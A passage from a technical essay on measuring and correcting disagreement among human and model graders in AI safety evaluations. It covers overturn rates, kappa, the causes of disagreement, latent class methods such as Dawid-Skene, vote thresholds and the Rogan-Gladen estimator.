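Even a rate for the same grader may not apply to a new evaluation. The HarmBench classifier had similar overturn rates in the two studies that tested it, but it made very different errors. In Gao's study, it caught 97% of the harmful responses and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. In Wan and colleagues' study, it caught only 56% of the harmful responses and flagged 0.6% of the harmless ones.

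Most of the harmless responses in the second study were refusals that every evaluator recognised, which explains the low rate of false alarms. The classifier's misses were mostly responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. It missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the annotator called harmful, and 14 of those 16 were of this kind.

Qwen2.5-7B illustrates the problem described earlier with reviewing only flagged responses. Its unsafe verdicts have the lowest overturn rate in the table, but people would have marked as unsafe 223 responses that it called safe.

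### How often people disagree

In the study with 1,050 pairs, the first human grader would have changed 15% of Gemini's harmful verdicts, and the second would have changed 42%. The second grader would also have changed 42% of the first grader's harmful verdicts. A developer who hired only the second grader might have rejected Gemini as a judge, although Gemini agreed with the first grader more than the two human graders agreed with each other.

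The researchers then used Gemini to label 42,000 pairs. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but the labels probably reflect the first person's broader idea of harm. Someone who shared the second person's view would label far fewer of the pairs harmful.

A judge can also pass or fail a validation test depending on which annotator the researchers compare it with. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people labelled 300 Bengali responses, and their kappa on whether a response was safe was 0.59. A Claude judge had a kappa of 0.67 with one of them and 0.56 with the other. The paper accepts the judge because 0.67 is above its threshold of 0.65, but 0.56 is below it.

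Reese and colleagues got higher agreement between human raters by asking specific questions. Two raters read 64 chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis and answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa across the 448 judgments was 0.80. Clinicians had helped write the questions and advised the raters, but neither rater had clinical training, so their agreement doesn't show that clinicians would have given the same answers.

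The raters then settled their differences to produce a consensus label for each judgment. Three model judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with that consensus, and a majority vote of the three had 0.74. The best judge's 0.75 should be compared with the raters' own average kappa with the consensus, which is about 0.90. Comparing it with the raters' kappa with each other makes the judge look almost as reliable as a person. That kappa is lower because whenever the raters disagreed, the consensus label matched one of theirs, so on average each rater differed from the consensus half as often as from the other rater.

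*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) reports lower agreement on a related task. The researchers wanted refusals that support people in distress, and had two students, one of psychology and one of business informatics, rate 50 answers. The students marked whether each answer refused and whether it referred the user to outside help, and rated its psychological grounding and relevance from 1 to 5. The best of three model judges had a kappa of 0.57 with one student and 0.61 with the other. The researchers use the judge only to compare versions of their system and don't claim that it is as reliable as a person.

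None of these papers gives enough counts to convert its kappas to overturn rates.

### Do newer judges disagree less?

Gao's judges were small, and some of the other judges are now old. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested much stronger ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 responses that two people had labelled. The two people disagreed on 29 (15%) of the 193 responses that both felt able to judge.

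Better models helped with cases where the judge under study was uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses in that group and flagged 26% of the harmless ones, compared with 58% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

They helped much less with ten responses that the first judge had confidently passed as safe but the human labels marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. If either had reviewed the first judge's verdicts, it would have upheld the other nine apparent mistakes, and the overturn rate would have been reassuringly low.

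Ten responses are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the labels may be doubtful. When the annotators disagreed, the study used one designated annotator's verdict, so a response could count as a missed harm even if the other annotator thought it was safe.

### Three judges, unanimous 22% of the time

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports the lowest agreement among these studies. It tests a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in models that other developers had retrained. Three model judges, with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, labelled 275,966 responses. All three gave the same label only 22.4% of the time, slightly below the 25% rate at which three coin tosses would match.

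| Pair of judges | Same label |
|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 53.5% |
| Llama and Gemma | 49.0% |
| Qwen and Gemma | 36.2% |

Some of this disagreement involved labels other than safe and unsafe. With only two possible labels, at least two of the three judges would agree on every response, and the three pairwise agreement rates would add up to 100% plus twice the unanimous rate, or 144.8%. They add up to 138.7%, so the judges gave three different labels on about 6% of responses.

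Han and Takahashi treat the low agreement as a sign that the items were difficult. That probably explains some of it, but with two labels, difficulty alone would push agreement between two judges towards 50%. Qwen and Gemma agreed only 36.2% of the time, so they probably applied different standards, with one judge favouring a label the other seldom used.

The 22.4% also combines results from 15 very different benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and of unnecessary refusals. Han and Takahashi took samples of 240 responses from four of them. Among responses with at least two usable verdicts, the judges were unanimous on 60% of those from a general knowledge test, 41% from HarmBench, 12% from a cybersecurity benchmark and 8% from a test of unnecessary refusals.

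Another model judge graded the same samples and agreed with 91% of the unanimous HarmBench verdicts and 71% of the split ones. On the cybersecurity benchmark, it agreed with a smaller share of the unanimous verdicts (39%) than of the split ones (53%), although only 28 verdicts were unanimous. In the 618-response audit described earlier, the human annotator rejected 21% of the unanimous verdicts.

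Three model judges can agree on most outputs. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all agreed on 87% of the outputs. Those judges were more capable and used the same rubric for a single kind of task. If each had called a random 78% of the outputs harmful, they would have been unanimous only about 49% of the time, so the large share of harmful outputs doesn't fully explain the agreement.

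### What makes graders disagree

#### Vague criteria

Graders agree more about things they can point to in the text. In the psychosis study, the jury's kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found a similar difference. People agreed with the model judge on 95% to 96% of cases when it checked an answer against a reference, but on 85% when it decided whether and why a response was a refusal.

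Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six model judges several questions about the same responses. One set contained 300 responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Another contained 56 responses to requests about violence, self-harm and crime. The table shows agreement between pairs of judges on the English versions, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

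| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence, self-harm and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Is the response safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Does it respond to cultural cues? | 85% (0.19) | 54% (0.03) |

Much of the disagreement about the safety of advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. When one of six judges dissents, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree, so a lone dissent on about 79% of the responses would be enough to lower agreement to 74%. If that happened, most of these responses weren't borderline. The instructions left unclear whether giving such advice was unsafe in itself, and Haiku answered that question differently from the other judges.

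Safety evaluations often don't specify whether harmful instructions that wouldn't work should count as harmful. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could cause harm. Their annotator counted faulty instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful but required fake news to be plausible. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if the result was useless. Two careful graders could disagree on every such response if they followed different rules.

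#### The type of harm

Graders with similar overall flag rates can disagree sharply about particular harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* ran three classifiers on the same responses from five models, some of which had received relevant documents along with a harmful question. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two. The table shows the share of responses each classifier flagged.

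| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, and none of those categories clearly covers fraud. It flagged about one of the 400 fraud responses, while WildGuard flagged about 65. If ShieldGemma reviewed WildGuard's 65 flags, it would overturn at least 64 of them, or 98%, mostly because fraud falls outside its policies.

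Because ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, the panel's two-out-of-three rule in effect requires both of the other classifiers to flag a fraud response before it counts as unsafe. The panel therefore has an unintentionally stricter standard for counting a response as unsafe when it involves fraud than when it involves chemical weapons.

#### Partial compliance

Many disputed responses neither refuse outright nor give the user everything requested. In Shaik and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled 432 responses harmful. Llama 3.1 405B changed 198 of those labels, 196 to ambiguous and two to safe. Across all 6,400 responses, exactly one judge chose ambiguous in 21% of cases, and one judge chose safe while the other chose harmful in 4%.

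In 261 of the 263 contradictions, GPT-4o labeled the response safe and Llama labeled it harmful. Llama labeled 997 responses harmful in total, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. The disagreement seems to come from different thresholds as well as ambiguous text.

The same judges also disagreed when the requests were clearer. They graded 1,600 responses to short, plainly dangerous requests and called no more than 6% of them ambiguous. But they directly contradicted each other more often, on 11% of the responses, with 92 contradictions in one direction and 85 in the other.

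Human annotators also disagree about how harmful a response is. The two annotators in the Bengali study had a kappa of 0.59 when they chose between safe and unsafe, but only 0.29 when they used four categories. The paper attributes the low figure to the line between partly harmful and harmful responses, which it calls subjective. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a response is safe can avoid this disagreement by combining those two categories, but a score that treats them differently will depend heavily on the annotator.

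#### Unfamiliar writing

Agreement between graders can depend on which model wrote the responses. *Beyond Creed* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 to judge responses from three models. The judges' kappa was 0.81 on responses from a Llama model, 0.72 for a Gemma model and 0.58 for a Qwen model. Some of the gap could come from different shares of harmful responses, since kappa depends on prevalence.

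Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common when responses were long or oddly worded, and less common when they were coherent and close to the subject of the request. They trained a program to predict ambiguous labels from such features and from details of the model that wrote the response. It was right about 83% of the time on HarmBench responses from six models excluded from its training data. Because incoherent text is hard to classify as harmful or safe, a weak model's safety score may partly reflect how well it writes.

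Style can affect safety judgments even when the content is the same. According to Gao, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) shows that changes in style can mislead safety classifiers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 model judges for sensitivity to apologetic or wordy phrasing and found that such biases can substantially distort a judge's verdict about which of two sources is safer.

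Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model rewrite each advice response in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first, while keeping the facts and overall assessment. Four of the six judges gave matching safety verdicts on at least 97% of pairs of versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78%. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts may have differed even on identical text. Some rewrites also made the advice more or less cautious, which could be a good reason to change a safety verdict.

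### When the choice of grader changes the result

Disagreement between graders can change which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues' annotator found almost no difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 under one attack, with attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, respectively. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 2 look safer.

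The moderation classifier's result was statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests, but it was probably wrong. The classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them contained standard refusal phrases. A significance test can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the grader measured harm.

Different graders also give very different results for Han and Takahashi's patch. The table shows the average change in safety score, in percentage points, for retrained versions of two small models.

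| Source of the verdicts | Versions of Llama-3.2-1B | Versions of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three judges | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen judge alone | +12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama judge alone | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma judge alone | −0.1 | −22.0 |

The majority vote shows a clear benefit for the Llama models, although two of the three judges show none individually. The single-judge figures leave out 3 of the 12 retrained models, which may account for some of the differences. Han and Takahashi reasonably describe the sizes of their improvements as directional, but for these small models even the direction depends on the judge.

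Larger differences are safer to rely on. Wan and colleagues also tested a second, much more effective attack, and all eight evaluators ranked it first for both models. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the measure.

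## Deciding whether a disagreement is an error

If a response has one correct verdict, every overturn means that one of the two graders made a mistake. The overturn rate doesn't show which grader was wrong, and a low rate doesn't mean that mistakes are rare.

### Why an overturn rate can't identify the worse grader

Suppose the first grader is wrong about a share *a* of responses, the second is wrong about a share *b*, and their errors are independent. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

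disagreement = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

Error rates of 5% and 15% give a disagreement rate of 18.5%, whichever grader has the lower rate.

Suppose the first grader is wrong on 5% of responses and the second on 15%, and the second reviews 10,000 responses. The second grader overturns 1,850 verdicts. Of those overturns, 1,425 (77%) replace a right verdict with a wrong one, and the other 425 correct a mistake. Because the second grader's verdicts are final, the review raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. If the graders' error rates are swapped, the second grader still overturns 1,850 verdicts, but 77% of the overturns are corrections and the error rate falls from 15% to 5%.

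Other pairs of error rates produce the same overturn rate:

| First grader's error rate | Second grader's error rate | Overturn rate | Overturns that introduce an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 100% |
| 5% | 15% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 10.3% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 50% |
| 15% | 5% | 18.5% | 23% |
| 18.5% | 0% | 18.5% | 0% |

The rate limits how often the graders can be wrong, even if their errors aren't independent. Their two error rates must add up to at least 18.5%, so one of the graders is wrong about at least 9.25% of responses. The error rates can't differ by more than 18.5 points, so if a separate test shows that the second grader is wrong 5% of the time, the first grader's error rate is at most 23.5%.

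### Graders that make the same mistakes

Two graders who are both wrong about a response agree on it, so nothing gets overturned. If *j* is the share of responses that both get wrong, then

disagreement = *a* + *b* − 2*j*

Suppose each grader misjudges 15% of responses. If their errors are independent, both misjudge 2.25% of responses, and the overturn rate is 25.5%. If they share two-thirds of their mistakes, the overturn rate is 10%. If they share all of them, the rate is zero, although 15% of the final verdicts are wrong.

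Model judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated responses, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

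Stronger judges made fewer errors, but a larger proportion of their errors were shared with other judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On pairs from a safety dataset, the three averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%.

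Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges that appeared to err 8% of the time would show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely moved. But their figures for this check are for the ten small judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference.

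Other research suggests the problem is real. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and an overly literal reading of the rubric, but its data can't show which of them are responsible.

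Choosing another company's model is not enough to make a second grader independent of the first. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models are much less accurate, so they are better suited to flagging verdicts for a person to check than to overturning them.

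### Estimating accuracy without a reference label

A third grader can show which of the first two is worse, provided that all three make independent errors. The disagreement formula can be rewritten as

1 − 2 × disagreement = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

Three graders form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. Suppose graders A and B disagree on 18.5% of responses, A and C on 14%, and B and C on 22%. The left-hand sides are 0.63, 0.72 and 0.56. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives

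(1 − 2*a*)² = 0.63 × 0.72 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81

so *a* is 5%. The same method gives 15% for B and 10% for C. Nobody had to label a single response.

This shortcut gives each grader one error rate, but most graders miss harm and raise false alarms at different rates. Their errors can then be correlated overall, even if they are independent among unsafe responses and among safe ones. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) argues that an earlier published solution based on pairwise agreement is incorrect. Latent class models avoid the problem by estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. ("Latent" means that nobody observes the true class, safe or unsafe.)

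#### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version for medical records, where several people may record different answers for the same patient. The input is a table of verdicts from several graders on the same responses. The output is an estimate of the prevalence, each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the probability that each response is unsafe. The method works as follows:

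1. Give each response a starting probability of being unsafe, such as the share of graders who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, accurate graders count for more than inaccurate ones. Suppose 20% of responses are unsafe. Graders A and B each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and grader C has 90% and 98%. Only C flags a particular response. The two possibilities are

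unsafe: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.0288

safe: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0144

The probability that the response is unsafe is 0.0288 ÷ (0.0288 + 0.0144), or 67%. A majority vote would have called it safe.

The method needs at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two graders give only three independent numbers, which is too few to estimate the five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two model graders, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

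#### The Hui-Walter method

Hui and Walter found another way to manage with two graders, which is to use two groups of items with different prevalence. Each group supplies three numbers, for six in total, and there are six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. For each group, the share of items that both graders flag is

both flag = *Se*₁*Se*₂*p* + (1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂)(1 − *p*)

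where *Se* and *Sp* are each grader's sensitivity and specificity and *p* is the group's prevalence. Similar equations cover the other patterns.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three conditions for using the method. The groups must differ in prevalence, each test must be equally accurate in both groups, and the tests must be independent once the true status is known.

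The method requires a grader to be equally accurate in both groups, which is difficult for a safety grader. An evaluator could easily find two groups with different prevalence, such as responses from a well-defended model and a poorly defended one, but the grader's sensitivity may also differ between them. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of harmful responses in one study from the previous section and 56% in another. If sensitivity changes that much between groups, the method will give wrong answers.

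#### When the graders aren't independent

Both methods in their standard form assume conditional independence. Among truly unsafe responses, a grader must be no more likely to flag a response that another grader flagged than one the other grader passed, and the same must hold among safe responses. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain why this assumption often fails in medicine. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and tests that work in the same way make the same mistakes. Model judges have both problems because they all tend to catch blatant harm and are trained similarly.

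As an extreme example, suppose 20% of responses are unsafe. Two judges are copies of each other, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a careful human has 95% for both. Because the copies always agree, the calculation estimates that they are perfect and attributes every disagreement to the human. It estimates the human's sensitivity as 65% instead of 95%, and the prevalence as 24% instead of 20%.

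Milder correlation also causes large errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to catch the same cases. They tested 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence and sample size, with 1,000 datasets for each. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by nearly 40. It also tended to underestimate prevalence, which in a safety evaluation would make the AI model look safer than it is.

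The usual checks didn't reliably detect the correlated tests. One common check looks for pairs of tests that agree more or less than the fitted model predicts. It identified the correlated pair in 12% of datasets but wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%, so an evaluator who relied on it would often have blamed the wrong graders.

Researchers can relax the independence assumption. Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for correlation even when researchers aren't sure there is any, because it loses little precision. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) builds the dependence between model judges into the calculation. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption altogether, so it gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate.

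Latent class methods are still often better than treating an imperfect grader as always correct. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, wrongly assuming that one test was perfect also produced large errors. But as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, a unanimous panel looks equally certain whether it is right or wrong. The verdict patterns also don't show which of the two classes is "unsafe", so the analyst has to assume that the graders are right more often than not. Evaluators should therefore check the estimates against expert labels for a random sample of responses.

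### Four causes of disagreement

Latent class methods also assume that every response has a true label. Whether it does depends on why the graders disagreed. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes of disagreement over offensive language into four groups: sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. These groups also suit safety grading well. In the table, "ambiguity" means an ambiguous rule, because evaluators can fix a rule.

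| Cause | Example | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A grader overlooks a harmful paragraph | The same grader regrades the item blind and reviews the written reasons | Correct the verdict |
| Ambiguous rule | The rule doesn't say whether changing the subject counts as a refusal | Graders regrade with a clearer rule | Rewrite the rule and regrade every affected item |
| Missing information | A grader can't tell whether a chemical recipe would work | Graders regrade with the missing facts | Supply the facts, or mark the item as undecidable |
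| Reasonable difference | Graders disagree about whether a joke is cruel enough to count | Independent experts also split | Report the split |

Only a slip is clearly the grader's fault, so treating every disagreement as a slip can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay them, when the more likely cause was unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

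#### Slips

Asking graders for written reasons makes slips easier to find. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a language task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it later rejected all their own reasons for it.

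The annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations, and 38% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Even then, the items averaged 1.28 accepted labels, so much of the disagreement wasn't error.

Annotators who changed their minds weren't always right to do so. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether this contradicted a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it did, then rejected that reason in the second round, though two colleagues accepted it. The annotators had also just read each other's reasons, so some may have deferred to the group. A blind regrade before they see any reasons would help to distinguish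 mistakes they catch themselves from changes made because others persuaded them.

#### Ambiguous rules

If a rule is ambiguous, clarifying it should reduce disagreement. But graders would agree on some disputed items when they regrade them anyway, because people and models change some verdicts at random, so testing a clarification requires a control group. Suppose two graders disagree on 100 responses. They regrade 50 with the old rule and agree on 20, then regrade the other 50 with a clearer rule and agree on 40. The clarification accounts for about 20 of those 40 agreements, and the other 20 would probably have happened without it.

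In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found unclear rules by working backwards from people's labels. They used DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. For each person, they trained a small program to predict their labels from features of the conversation, then compared its rules with those of a program trained on expert labels.

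Some people had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called those replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. The method only roughly approximates a grader's rules. In tests on five model judges, the programs correctly predicted 71% to 83% of new labels.

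Evaluators can also test a rule for ambiguity before anyone uses it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines "consequential ambiguity" as how much people disagree when they apply a statement to specific cases, so a rule that sounds precise can still score badly.

Model judges may not follow clearer rules. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites a benchmark in which judges received modified definitions of safety that should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but only 5% changed. So a rule may have been ambiguous even if clarifying it has no effect on a model judge.

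A very detailed rule can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who wrote strict definitions of television violence to get high agreement. Their definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

#### Missing information

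A clearer rule won't help if graders can't see the information they need. For example, an AI agent may report that it deleted a customer's records, and a grader who sees only that message can't tell whether it did. Showing both graders the agent's log should settle the dispute. If they still disagree, missing information was not the only cause.

Graders need an "I can't tell" option for this test to work. Without one, they have to guess, and their guesses look like differences of opinion. Harvey and colleagues call items that graders can't judge "impossible" and recommend reprocessing the data or removing the items. As with abstentions, evaluators should report how many they remove.

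#### Reasonable differences

Disagreements that remain after these tests may be real differences of judgment. This is more likely if each grader gives the same verdict when they regrade the item, and if several experts working independently also disagree about it.

A single split vote among experts is weak evidence that a response has no clear answer. If five experts are each right 90% of the time about responses that do have a clear answer, they will still split 3–2 on about 8% of them. Among 40 disputed responses, an evaluator should therefore expect about three such splits even if every response has a clear answer. If the experts split on 20, individual mistakes are unlikely to account for that many.

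Some disagreements correlate with raters' backgrounds. In one DICES conversation, a chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated raters as a group called the conversation unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference, and they warn against using such patterns to predict an individual's opinion.

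They also point out that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate. For example, someone has to decide whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a racist remark, and whoever writes the clearer rule makes that decision for everyone else.

Whether graders disagree about an item also depends on the question they are asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had people rate chatbot responses one at a time and choose between pairs of the same responses. The items that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap score of 0.25 out of 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous under all conditions. Each item had only two annotators, so some of the mismatch is probably chance, but the result is a good reason to try a different question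 before deciding that a response has no right grade.

### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Sometimes a single grader thinks that both verdicts are reasonable, for example because a response is toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between people because it can occur with only one grader. Most evaluations make graders pick one answer, which hides the indeterminacy.

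Suppose 100 people read a response. Fifty think only "safe" is reasonable, 20 think only "unsafe" is, and 30 think both are. If they have to choose one, and the 30 split evenly, the vote is 65 to 35 for safe. If they can instead select every answer they find reasonable (a "response set"), 80 select safe and 50 select unsafe. Many other situations would produce the same forced vote, including one in which nobody thinks both answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions tell graders what to do when more than one answer seems right.

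Two graders can hold the same view of a response and still overturn each other. If both think it could go either way, but one picks "unsafe" when in doubt and the other picks "safe", the overturn reflects their habits and neither has made a mistake.

These habits can also distort the choice of a model judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices, while Mistral Small ranked second to last. When they scored the judges against response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well.

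That reversal shows that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. The researchers had no real response sets from people for these tasks, so they reconstructed them under a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The more often they assumed people would accept both, the larger the gap between the two methods. All eight models are also old by now.

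Their simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it when both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, graders can select every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set for each item. For a dataset that already contains forced choices, their experiments found that about 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were nearly as useful as full response sets.

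Evaluators can use the same idea to interpret overturns better. After recording a blind verdict, the reviewer can look at the first verdict and say whether it was reasonable. If a reviewer overturns 40 verdicts but considers 25 of them reasonable, the other 15 are candidates for error.

### Setting a threshold

A developer has to decide whether to release a model and can't answer "maybe." Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had this problem, because their projects needed one label for each item, even though they believed some items were truly ambiguous.

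The decision has to be final, but the individual labels don't, because evaluators can keep all the votes until then and apply a threshold at the end. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the verdicts should choose how to settle the ambiguous cases, because the right choice depends on the purpose. A children's app might block anything that is harmful on any reasonable reading, while a research tool might allow the same content.

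Suppose ten reviewers each grade 1,000 responses, with these results:

| Reviewers who say "unsafe" | Responses |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| 1 or 2 | 50 |
| 3 to 5 | 20 |
| 6 to 9 | 15 |
| All 10 | 15 |

If a response counts as unsafe when most reviewers say so, the model's unsafe rate is 3%. If three votes are enough, the rate is 5%, and if one vote is enough, it is 10%. A developer with a 4% limit would release the model under the majority rule but not under the other two. Someone who saw only the majority labels could not tell how much the decision depended on the rule. The developer should choose the number of votes required before seeing the results, since it would otherwise be easy to pick a rule that the model passes.

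Slips matter more when the threshold is very low. If each reviewer independently flags 0.5% of harmless responses by mistake, about 5% of harmless responses will get at least one unsafe vote. These mistakes could account for nearly all of the 50 responses with one or two unsafe votes. Evaluators should therefore check for slips before treating a lone dissent as a minority view.

A distribution of votes also depends on who voted. Korn and Welty describe D3code, a dataset with offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender. Ten reviewers from one company's office can't represent that range of views, however carefully they work. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe even though the overall majority called them safe. A developer may have good reasons to follow the majority, but publishing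 the votes with a description of the reviewers lets others see whose objections the threshold excluded.

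## Correcting a safety score for grader error

The score usually comes from a cheap grader, whatever threshold a developer picks. Reviewing a sample of its verdicts shows how often the grader is wrong, and evaluators can use these error rates to correct the score for the whole evaluation, including the responses nobody reviewed. The correction changes only the overall score, so it doesn't identify which unreviewed verdicts are wrong. It also treats the reviewers' labels as correct, so their mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

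### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The classic method comes from medical screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. A grader's unsafe verdicts are a mixture of unsafe responses that it caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

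Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

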